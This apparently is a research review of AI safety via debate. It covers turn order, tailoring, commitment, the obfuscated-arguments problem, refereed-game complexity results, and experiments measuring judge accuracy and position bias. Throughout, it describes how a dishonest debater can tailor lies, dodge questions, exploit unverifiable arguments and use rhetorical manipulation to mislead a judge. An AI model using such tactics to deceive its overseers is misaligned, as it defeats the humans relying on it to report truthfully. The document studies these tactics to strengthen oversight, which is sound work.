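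Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, formally define debate so that both debaters send a message in every round without seeing the other's message for that round. They note that this also covers turn-taking, because the debaters can alternate sending empty messages. Simultaneous turns therefore don't reduce what debate can decide in theory, as long as the number of rounds can increase.

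With a fixed number of rounds, simultaneous turns limit how far an argument can develop. In a three-round sequential debate, each speech after the first can answer the one before it, so the longest chain of replies has six speeches. In a three-round simultaneous debate, the longest chain has three: a claim, an objection and an answer to the objection. An experiment that gives both formats three rounds therefore changes how deep the argument can go as well as what the debaters have seen before they speak.

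### Tailoring and commitment

Bob wins the prime debate by tailoring, which means basing each statement on what the opponent has just said. Dishonest debaters can also tailor. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

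Bob made up the grass to fit a fact Alice had already disclosed. If he had described the photograph first, he might have put the dog on a carpet, and the green spot would have contradicted his description. But Alice also tailored her rebuttal to Bob's story, because she had no reason to discuss blades of grass until he mentioned one.

A dishonest second speaker can also choose which points to answer. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments without answering the others. This keeps debates short, but it also gives a dishonest debater a reason to attack the weakest argument and skip the strongest. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated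 it.

Speaking second also makes it easier to avoid early commitments. In the digit game, the liar did much worse when it had to name its false digit in advance, even though the players still took turns. The honest player therefore benefited from the liar's fixed answer and could still respond to every move.

The argument for blind commitment is that a liar has to take a position before learning which facts will come out. The main objection is that the honest debater also has to commit without this information, and may need it more.

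In the prime debate, an honest Alice loses nothing by splitting the range before she knows which half Bob will pick, because the true counts are the same either way. An honest Bob who has to choose before seeing her split goes from a certain win to a 1 in 10 chance of winning. So it works best for Alice to commit first and Bob to reply. In general, moving without seeing the opponent's choice can badly hurt an honest debater who is checking a claim, but it hardly affects one who is making a claim.

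Some protocols add blind moves to a debate that otherwise alternates. Doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper, lets a debater or the judge cross-examine a separate copy of either debater. With language models, the experimenter can create this copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's context. A liar who changes the story to suit each objection will find it hard to stay consistent with a copy that hasn't seen the objections.

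The same protocol needs random numbers to represent uncertain human judgments. To generate one, a separate copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. Neither copy can see the other's number. If one copy could see that the other had supplied 0.3, it could force a result of 0.9 by choosing 0.6.

### One long speech and one short reply

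The PSPACE argument assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't limit how much computation the honest debater needs. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater must be able to win using not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the main protocol, Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step. Bob reads her work and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The roles are unequal because Alice has to justify everything, while Bob needs to find only one mistake. The paper also gives a version without cross-examination, in which Alice states what the state of the computation is at its midpoint and Bob picks which half to dispute, as in the prime debate.

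One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this estimate, human raters judge only that study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small errors in predicting those judgments can't add up to a large change in the final answer.

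Alice could argue about the primes up to 16 in the same way, by listing her running count after each number. If she falsely counts 15 as prime, her count rises from six to seven at 15. Bob points to that step, so the debate takes one exchange instead of four. But the halving method would still work when the list is too long for Alice to write out in the time she has.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. They model a task as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps called gates, and compare two ways of debating the circuit's output.

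In one method, the debaters alternate at every level of the circuit. A statement of the form "P and Q" is false if either part is false, so the debater who says it is false picks the part to examine. A statement of the form "P or Q" is true if either part is true, so the debater who says it is true picks. They continue until they reach a single fact that the judge can look up. The judge reads one choice per level, which takes a long time if the circuit is deep.

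In the other method, Alice writes down the result of every gate and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives and then three of Alice's values, for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate. Bob's choice is useful only because he has read Alice's values.

By the main theorem, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything in PSPACE, and slightly more. Changing which debater starts alters the number of bits by at most one. The choice of first speaker therefore makes almost no difference for perfect debaters in this setting, as long as they can alternate for as many turns as they need. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could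 read similarly few bits with weaker debaters.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debater who hears the opponent's claim can't always find the error in it. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably attack a true one and lose.

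This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making Alice write out an argument that a person could check in full, which takes more work than expanding only the disputed parts. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues tries to avoid that extra work by changing who chooses what to examine. After Bob, the estimator, gives his probabilities for the smaller claims, Alice, the prover, picks one for the next round. She then says whether his estimate was too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.

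Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the earlier protocols Bob had to find the flaw in her argument. Suppose she gives ten smaller claims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his error there is at most about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of the errors she can identify, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw from both debaters.

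Alice has to see Bob's estimates before she chooses which claim to examine. If she chose first, a dishonest Bob could give an accurate probability for that claim and false ones for the rest. Alice now does part of the checking, so she also gets the right to reply.

The available reward grows each round, and human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities in the final round. An honest Alice can therefore lose several rounds to false estimates and still earn more than she lost once Bob or the human judge has to give a true answer.

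But Bob can defeat some correct arguments by slightly lowering many probabilities. If a conclusion requires ten steps to all be right, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the main claim's probability. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

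An honest Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this protocol in an outline of how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe. They say that the protocol gives no answer, rather than a false one, when an argument is unstable, and that the protocol won't be very useful if this happens often.

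### What simultaneous and hidden moves can decide

Complexity theorists were studying similar contests, called refereed games, before AI debate was proposed. In these games, two players with unlimited computing power try to convince a fast referee of opposite answers. The table compares several formats. "Polynomially many" means the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

| Format | What it can decide |
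|---|---|
| One simultaneous message from each player | S₂P, which lies within the second level of the ladder |
| One message, then one reply | The second level ("there is an *x* such that for every *y*") |
| Polynomially many turns, all public | PSPACE |
| Private questions from the referee, then one simultaneous answer from each player | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many turns, with private messages to and from the referee | EXP, everything solvable in exponential time |

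Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, review the results for short games. When both players send a single message simultaneously, the honest player needs a message that wins whatever the opponent sends. Letting the players choose their messages at random doesn't enlarge the class of problems these games can decide, as long as the honest player still wins with high probability. Theorists generally expect this class to be smaller than the one for games with a message and a reply, but nobody has proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P.

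Simultaneous answers become much more powerful if the referee first sends each player a private question. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a single such exchange can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class that a long public debate with alternating turns can decide. The players still can't respond to each other, but it is harder for them to tailor a lie because neither knows what the referee asked the other.

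Longer games with private messages reach EXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists as an open question how powerful private games are when the number of turns is fixed at three or more. Forgetting can add more power. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) describes a result in which players who forget part of the earlier game can settle a class of questions at least as large as EXP. Cross-examination has a similar effect, because each copy answers without remembering the debate.

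These results show that hidden information can partly replace alternation, but they don't apply to ordinary simultaneous debates, in which both debaters know the question and the judge asks nothing in private. It is also unclear whether they would hold with human judges, because the proofs by Feige and Kilian use algebraic methods that require an exact description of the computation being checked, and nobody can describe human judgment that precisely. The paper on doubly-efficient debate points out that some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover are false when the computation can query a black box, such as a person's opinion. Its protocols avoid this problem because the judge only has to ask a person about the step Bob disputes.

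## Turn order in experiments with people

In the proofs, an honest debater who finds a flaw can always get the judge to look at it. Human debaters have found this much harder, and researchers have designed turn rules partly to help them. None of the studies below randomly assigned people to simultaneous or sequential turns, so their evidence about turn order is indirect. Much of it is the researchers' reasons for choosing a format.

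### OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people stood in for future AI systems. *Writeup*, a 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

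The early debates were sequential, with debaters alternating free-text statements of up to 350 characters. They didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could interact with the debaters. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding another question. Alternating turns let the honest debater press the point, but free text also let each speaker change the subject. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions were still open.

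The team also worried about asymmetries between the debaters. A dishonest argument often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this framework than when the honest debater was building a case. The post also mentions, in one sentence, a concern about "first- or last-mover advantages", but it doesn't say which the team expected or report win rates by speaking order. The first speaker probably benefits from controlling the framing, which could offset any benefit of having the last word.

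In response, the team adopted rules under which both debaters build a case and both attack one.

1. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Having read each other's arguments, both simultaneously write objections, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

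The debate ends when it reaches a set number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then bases the decision mainly on the final round, which should concern one narrow claim.

A commenter on the post summarized the procedure as each side arguing without seeing the other's argument, then refuting without seeing the other's refutation, and a reply confirmed this. The commenter also passed on a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant, with whom they had discussed the procedure, to use it for any two competing claims, not just a claim and its denial.

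The debaters take every step in these rules simultaneously, but both can still use their objections to reply to each other's arguments. In a one-round sequential debate, only Bob gets to reply. The last word remains a problem because neither debater can answer the objections in the final round. The rules also aren't fully symmetrical, because the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as a deliberately conservative assumption.

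Debaters who write without seeing each other's arguments can still decide later what their own arguments meant. In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The count of two is right only if the range includes 5, but then the total counts 5 twice. The honest debater can object to either the count or the total, and the dishonest debater can then choose whichever meaning avoids the objection.

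The team addressed this by letting debaters cross-examine a copy of the opponent from the time the opponent wrote the claim. In the example, the copy says that "between" means more than 5 and at most 10. That leaves only 7, so the honest debater knows to attack the count.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed substitutes. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, Bob and his partner both answer her question, but the partner has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and her side wins the debate if her partner can pick out the one from Bob's partner. This tests whether reading the later speeches changed Bob's answer, and so whether speaking order affects a single answer. The team hadn't tried it when they wrote the post. They also report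 no comparison of judge accuracy before and after the change to simultaneous moves.

### One argument each, then a rebuttal

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University (NYU) next tried much shorter debates about reading comprehension. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), they asked people who knew a long passage to write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole passage, then tried to pick the correct answer using these arguments, but the arguments didn't help. With one argument per side and no replies, the format works much like a one-round simultaneous debate.

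One explanation was that debate needs some back-and-forth. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. People again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

Together, the two studies come closer than the others to testing whether a chance to reply matters, because the second adds a reply to the format of the first. But they are weak evidence that replies are useless. Michael and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, point out that the judges could look at the passage themselves for 90 seconds. Judges who can skim the passage may learn as much from it as from the debaters, and so pay little attention to the arguments in either round, in which case neither the arguments nor their order could make much difference.

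The debates also stopped after a single refutation. Michael and colleagues suspect this affected the arguments, because the writers didn't have to keep defending their claims until the judge was satisfied.

### Blind openings, then replies

In the later NYU experiment, the judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Michael and colleagues state clearly that only the opening statements were simultaneous, but some later work treats the experiment as an example of simultaneous debate. Carro and colleagues, for instance, cite it alongside Khan and colleagues when they describe their own simultaneous design. The confusion may come from the prompt for GPT-4, the language model that replaced the human debaters in part of the experiment. As printed, the prompt describes both debaters as arguing simultaneously in each round, but according to a footnote, this wording applied only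 to the first round.

Michael and colleagues chose the blind opening after pilot debates among themselves, for two reasons. If one debater opened alone, that debater's position could bias the framing of the whole debate. A dishonest debater who went second could also build a story around the honest debater's argument, whereas a blind opening forces the dishonest debater to come up with one unaided. The researchers made the later rounds sequential to keep the debate on a consistent thread and make it easier for the judge to follow.

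This division of labour fits the prime debate, where moving without seeing the opponent's move hurt an honest debater who was checking a claim but not one who was making it. But the reasons given for it come from running pilots, and the paper doesn't report how accurate judges were with other turn orders.

Debater B always had the last word, but neither debater knew which round would be the last, because the judge decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues argue that this keeps debaters under pressure not to lie, since the opponent may always get another turn. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, and debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. A typical debate therefore had one blind round and one or two sequential ones.

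Judges who stopped early could lose the benefit of replies. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after a single round, before either debater had answered the other. In another 8%, they stopped immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. The percentages in the paper's error analysis fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so these would be six and two debates, respectively. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

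One debate in the paper shows how the replies worked. The debaters disagreed about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a science fiction story, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued, correctly, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted Pashkov saying he favoured any disturbance close to the United States.

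| Point in the debate | Judge's probability for A's answer |
|---|---|
| Before the debate | 50% |
| After the blind openings | 30% |
| After the first round of replies | 60% |
| After the second round of replies | 99% |

The blind openings moved the judge towards the wrong answer. Debater A then objected that B's evidence showed only that the sale took place, and later that B's quotation came from before the scene in which Pashkov set the Cubans up. Debater B spoke last but gained little from it, because B used the turn to supply a longer quotation that the judge had asked for instead of contesting A's evidence. The judge decided for A partly because B hadn't contested that evidence. The researchers chose this transcript as an interesting case, so it can't show how often this happens.

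Debaters quite often failed to reply to each other's arguments, which contributed to 21% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters, although both had the same turn order. Judge accuracy was 78% in 87 GPT-4 debates and 84% in 154 human debates, a difference that was not statistically significant.

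Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the two answers to debaters A and B, so the honest debater should have written second in about half the debates. The 84% figure therefore averages over both orders. They checked whether accuracy varied with the judge, the story and the question, but didn't report it separately by whether the honest debater wrote first or second.

Such a split would also be imprecise. With 77 debates in each position and an overall accuracy of 84%, a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance. An advantage of about 3 points, which Irving and colleagues found with committed liars in the digit game, would be too small to detect.

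### Simultaneous debates read by the public

Carro and colleagues used a fully simultaneous format in October 2026 and recruited 507 people online as judges. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each with three rounds and a limit of 100 words per speech. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology. They prepared each debate in two orders to reduce position bias, making 200 debates in total. Judges read a finished debate and couldn't question the debaters.

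The researchers avoided sequential turns because an earlier experiment by some of them had found that language model judges were biased towards the second speaker. That experiment did not test whether people share this bias, so the choice was a precaution for human judges.

A simultaneous opening can still contain a rebuttal when the experimenter assigns the answers. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country funded exploratory research and dropped it as not viable. Debater 1's opening speech cited the Concorde airliner as evidence that supersonic travel was viable. Debater 2's argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Neither had read the other's speech, but each knew which statement the other had to defend. Simultaneous turns prevent debaters from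 replying to the particular evidence in the other speech, such as the Concorde.

In the main debate condition, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. In the consultancy condition, 80 people did the same, but instead of reading a debate they exchanged messages with a single model arguing for one statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
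| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, and far more people corrected a mistake than made a new one. But with 92 judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is compatible with guessing. The debate group started below 50%, so random answers would also have raised its score. Most of the gain came from people who began with a false belief about the general topic, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

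In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not reliably better than chance.

The main results group the human judges by their prior beliefs, not by which side they read first. Using two orders should balance out position bias across the study, but the combined accuracy doesn't show how large that bias was. In another condition, each participant discussed the question with two language models after reading the debate, and Carro and colleagues randomised which model spoke first. The reported accuracy for this condition also combines the two orders.

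### Why the accuracy figures can't be compared

The studies differ in much more than their turns.

| Study | Turns | Debaters | What the judge could consult | Judge accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Alternating, later simultaneous arguments and objections | People | The debaters' statements | No comparison of the formats |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | One argument per side | People | The arguments, and the passage for 90 seconds | No improvement |
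| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Arguments, then counter-arguments | People | The arguments, and the passage for 90 seconds | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | Blind opening, then sequential | People | The debate, verified quotations and answers to questions | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues | Simultaneous | Claude Opus 4.5 | A finished transcript | 57.6% |

Accuracy was 26 points higher in the mostly sequential debates of Michael and colleagues than in the simultaneous debates of Carro and colleagues. But the judges in the Michael study could also rely on verified quotations, ask questions and learn from feedback over many debates. They worked alongside experienced competitive debaters, whereas the online participants in the Carro study each judged a single debate between models.

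The consultancy results show how much these other differences could matter. Accuracy with consultancy was 74% in the NYU experiment and 48.75% in the 2026 one. This 25-point gap is almost as large as the gap for debate, and the order in which debaters write can't explain any of it, because consultancy has no second debater.

Comparing debate with consultancy within each study removes some of the differences between the studies. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points in the NYU experiment and by 9 points in the 2026 one, but the margin of error on the difference between those leads is about 18 points, so their similarity is only weak evidence that turn order made no difference. When measured by improvement over the judges' starting beliefs, debate's advantage is about 19 points in the 2026 experiment and still about 10 in the NYU one, where judges started close to 50%. The simultaneous format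 looks better on that measure, though neither study provides evidence that turn order caused the difference.

Khan and colleagues also found that simultaneous debates helped human judges, but that doesn't show whether sequential ones would have helped more.

A direct test would randomly assign the same kinds of questions, debaters and judges to the simultaneous and sequential formats. It would also randomise whether the honest debater writes second, and separate the effect of writing second from any position bias. Both formats would need to allow equally long chains of replies.

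The main obstacle is probably the effort of running enough debates. If accuracy is around 84%, detecting a 10-point difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 260 debates in each format, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 940. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between people, along with their other sessions, in about seven months with 19 participants.

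## Judges who favour the side they read first or last

A judge's bias towards the side it reads first or last affects any comparison of turn formats. Researchers can measure this position bias in model judges by showing them the same speeches in both orders. Human judges are harder to test, and the evidence about them is harder to interpret.

### The swap test

Suppose a judge reads 100 simultaneous debates with Alice's speech above Bob's in every round, and picks Alice's answer in 70 of them. The experimenter then puts Bob's speeches on top, changes nothing else, and has the judge read all 100 again. The judge now picks Alice's answer in 50. Averaging the two results gives Alice an order-free win rate of 60%. Being read first adds 10 percentage points to a debater's win rate, raising Alice's from 60% to 70% and Bob's from 40% to 50%.

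If Alice wins with probability *p*₁ when the judge reads her first and *p*₂ when the judge reads her second, her order-free win rate is (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 and the position effect is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2.

Averaging results over the two orders makes the comparison between debaters fair, but the judge is still biased. A judge who always picks the first side gives every debater a win rate of exactly 50%, which looks the same as if the judge found them all equally convincing.

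The net difference can also understate how many verdicts depend on the order. In the example, at least 20 verdicts must have changed, but there could be more. If 35 debates went from Alice to Bob after the swap and 15 went from Bob to Alice, her total would still fall from 70 to 50, although half the verdicts had changed. Researchers therefore need to count the changed verdicts in each direction as well as the net difference.

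The test needs simultaneous transcripts because a reply makes no sense if the judge reads it before the speech it answers. In a sequential debate, the experimenter could swap the debaters' names and leave the speeches in place, but that would only show whether the judge prefers a name.

A model judge can read a debate in both orders without remembering the first reading. Because people do remember, an experimenter has to show each order to different people, which takes many more judgments. If judges are right about half the time, detecting a 10-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the two orders takes about 390 judges per order, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level.

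### Khan and colleagues' debates in both orders

Khan and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. In the main experiments, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds of simultaneous turns.

| Judge accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
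|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers wrote the debaters' prompts without reference to position or the opponent's name so that the model judges could read each debate in both orders. A speech that mentioned "Debater B" would have referred to the wrong side after the order was swapped.

All the model judges tested showed some position bias, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest, showed the most. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes it an assistant, always picked answer A when the researchers tried to use it to measure confidence.

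When the swap changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the model was usually less confident, as one would expect if position decides close cases. But Khan and colleagues report that in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident despite reversing its decision. They probably mean 25% of the reversals, since a judge that confidently contradicted itself in a quarter of all debates could hardly have reached 76% accuracy. On either reading, checking the other order is safer than relying on the judge's confidence.

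In these transcripts, Debater A always argues for answer A and always comes first, so swapping the debaters changes both an answer's letter and its place on the page. A judge that likes the letter A would look as if it preferred the first speaker. Separating the two preferences would take four versions of each transcript, with each answer labelled A or B and placed first or second. The averaged result is fair without this separation because the average cancels both preferences, but anyone who wants to know whether reading order influences judges would need it.

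For the human trials, Khan and colleagues generated each debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. They couldn't just rearrange the text, because in some of these debates the judge asked questions between rounds and could refer to a debater by name or letter. The two versions contained different speeches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reading order.

The researchers describe people's position bias as minimal compared with the models', although they also say it was similar to GPT-4-Turbo's. People's bias was larger when they saw only the question and the two answers, without a debate. Perhaps people rely on the order of the answers when they have no other basis for choosing, and a debate gives them a better one.

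In these experiments, GPT-4-Turbo judged about as accurately after a single round, with no replies, as after several, and weaker judges became clearly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds, so that debaters could criticise the opponent in the second and defend themselves in the third. The honest debater chose poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and failed to answer the opponent's arguments properly in 26%.

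The researchers' method of selecting speeches may have weakened the debaters' replies. For each speech, the program generated 16 candidates and kept the one that another copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. The opponent's speech for that round didn't exist yet, so the researchers substituted a stock sentence in which the opponent only insisted on being right. The selection therefore rewarded speeches that beat an opponent with no arguments, which probably made the debaters better at presenting a case than at preparing for an answer.

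### First or last?

Model judges don't all favour the same position. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), Liu, Liu and He tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of debates. Both models favoured the second of the two options listed in the prompt and tended to favour the side that spoke last in the debate. The labels also affected their judgments, especially labels that implied a ranking, such as numbers. Liu, Liu and He attributed the preference for the second option to prompt design, so a different prompt might have weakened or reversed it.

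These models are now old, but the experiment that led Carro and colleagues to avoid sequential turns showed a similar preference. The most recent evidence comes from a set of debates that both people and models judged.

### The detective debates

The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) were much more accurate when the correct side spoke first. Researchers at Brown University recruited 369 people online, and each judged one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent rival. The judges had to open the speeches in order, with a short wait at each, and could look back at earlier ones before deciding.

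The main question was whether rhetorical tricks could sway a judge. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or kept returning to an opening claim. The other four debates had no manipulation.

| | Correct side first | Correct side second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates (369 judges) | 63% | 41% |
| No manipulation (72 judges) | 75% | 32% |
| With manipulation (297 judges) | 60% | 43% |

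Speaking order also affected how well the manipulation worked. Judges picked the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. By the same arithmetic as in the swap test, speaking first added about 8 percentage points and the manipulation about 9, so speaking order seems to have mattered nearly as much as the manipulation.

The meaning of these figures depends on how the debates were written. A language model wrote every speech from a fixed plan, although the researchers describe the debaters as taking turns and responding to each other, which suggests a sequential debate. Each side's opening retold the story using preselected facts, its argument made an accusation, and its rebuttal answered the opponent's planned accusation. The researchers instructed the model not to use the opponent's actual wording. When they added a manipulation to one side, they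 rewrote that side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged.

The second speaker therefore had no more information than the first. In terms of what each debater had seen, these debates were like simultaneous ones, except that the rebuttals could answer a case the writer knew from the plan. The 22-point gap can't be a last-mover advantage, and it also favours the first speaker rather than the last.

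The pattern might still not be a position bias. The researchers used only four stories and never swapped the order of the speeches. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. This balance only ensures that the correct side speaks first about half the time, so the effect of position could still be confounded with differences between the stories, although the researchers argue that it isn't. If the two stories in which the correct side spoke first were also the easier ones, judges would show the same pattern even if order didn't affect them.

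If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned it at random across the four stories, the two easiest would both have had the correct side first one time in six. The paper's small *p*-values don't account for this, because they treat the 369 judges as independent even though the judges shared four stories.

The stories come from a website where readers vote on who is guilty after reading the whole text, and these votes give a rough measure of each story's difficulty. The researchers also showed every debate to six language models. The table below compares the readers' votes and the models' results with the accuracy of the 242 human judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

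| Story | Correct side spoke | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit, out of those for culprit and rival | Human judges correct | Model verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |

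The readers' votes divide the stories into an easier pair and a harder pair. In each pair, the correct side spoke first in one story and second in the other. People did much better when the correct side spoke first, by 21 points in one pair and 37 in the other, which makes it less likely that those stories just happened to be easy.

The models did the opposite, and were about 20 points more accurate in both pairs when the correct side spoke second. Without manipulation, they were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. People and models read the same speeches in the same order, so the simplest explanation is that people lean towards the first speaker and these models towards the second. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

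But the judges also differed from one another. On the four debates without manipulation, GPT-4.1 Mini picked the second speaker every time, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview picked the first speaker in all 34 debates about the quarterback and briefcase stories, and the second speaker in 30 of the 34 about the other two stories. Its choices seem to have depended on the story rather than the speaking order, and averaging over six models can make such preferences look like a shared position bias.

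Readers' votes are also an imperfect guide to a debate's difficulty, because each debate presents only some of the evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, the culprit's high heels leave marks in the carpet. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Judges cited such evidence 53 times in the two stories where the correct side spoke first and three times in the other two. Excluding those judges from all four stories still leaves a gap of 61% to 40%, so physical clues don't seem to explain the whole difference.

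The human judges probably favoured the first speaker, but these debates don't give a precise estimate of how much. No speech borrows the opponent's wording, so the researchers could settle the question by showing new judges the same debates with the speeches in reverse order.

The openings may also have made the first position unusually valuable. The judges knew nothing about the case, and the first speech told them what had happened and who was involved, using facts chosen to suit one side. They already had a story in mind when they read the second version. The first speaker would have less influence over how the judge sees the case if the judge knew the background or read a neutral summary first.

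### Labels that survived a swap

A debate system for labelling search results showed almost no effect of order. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used debates to decide whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B starts by claiming that the passage is relevant, and a second copy claims that it isn't. The turns are simultaneous, since in each round both copies read the arguments from the previous round, criticise them and give a new label. If the copies agree, their label stands, and if they still disagree after two rounds, a person decides.

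The researchers ran the debates with the "relevant" side first and then with the "irrelevant" side first. Of 676 labels, 654 (96.7%) stayed the same. Of the 22 that changed when the "irrelevant" side went first, 14 became "relevant" and 8 became "irrelevant". If anything, the labels moved towards the side that now came second, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time.

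This comparison is better controlled than the detective debates because every passage appeared in both orders. But it tests debaters rather than an outside judge, and the debate ends when they agree. A debater that has to produce its own arguments may be less sensitive to the order of the transcript than a judge that only reads it.

The 676 cases also leave out those in which the debaters failed to agree. These are likely to be the hardest cases, where a small influence would matter most. The share of cases that went to a human rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.4%, when the "irrelevant" side came first.

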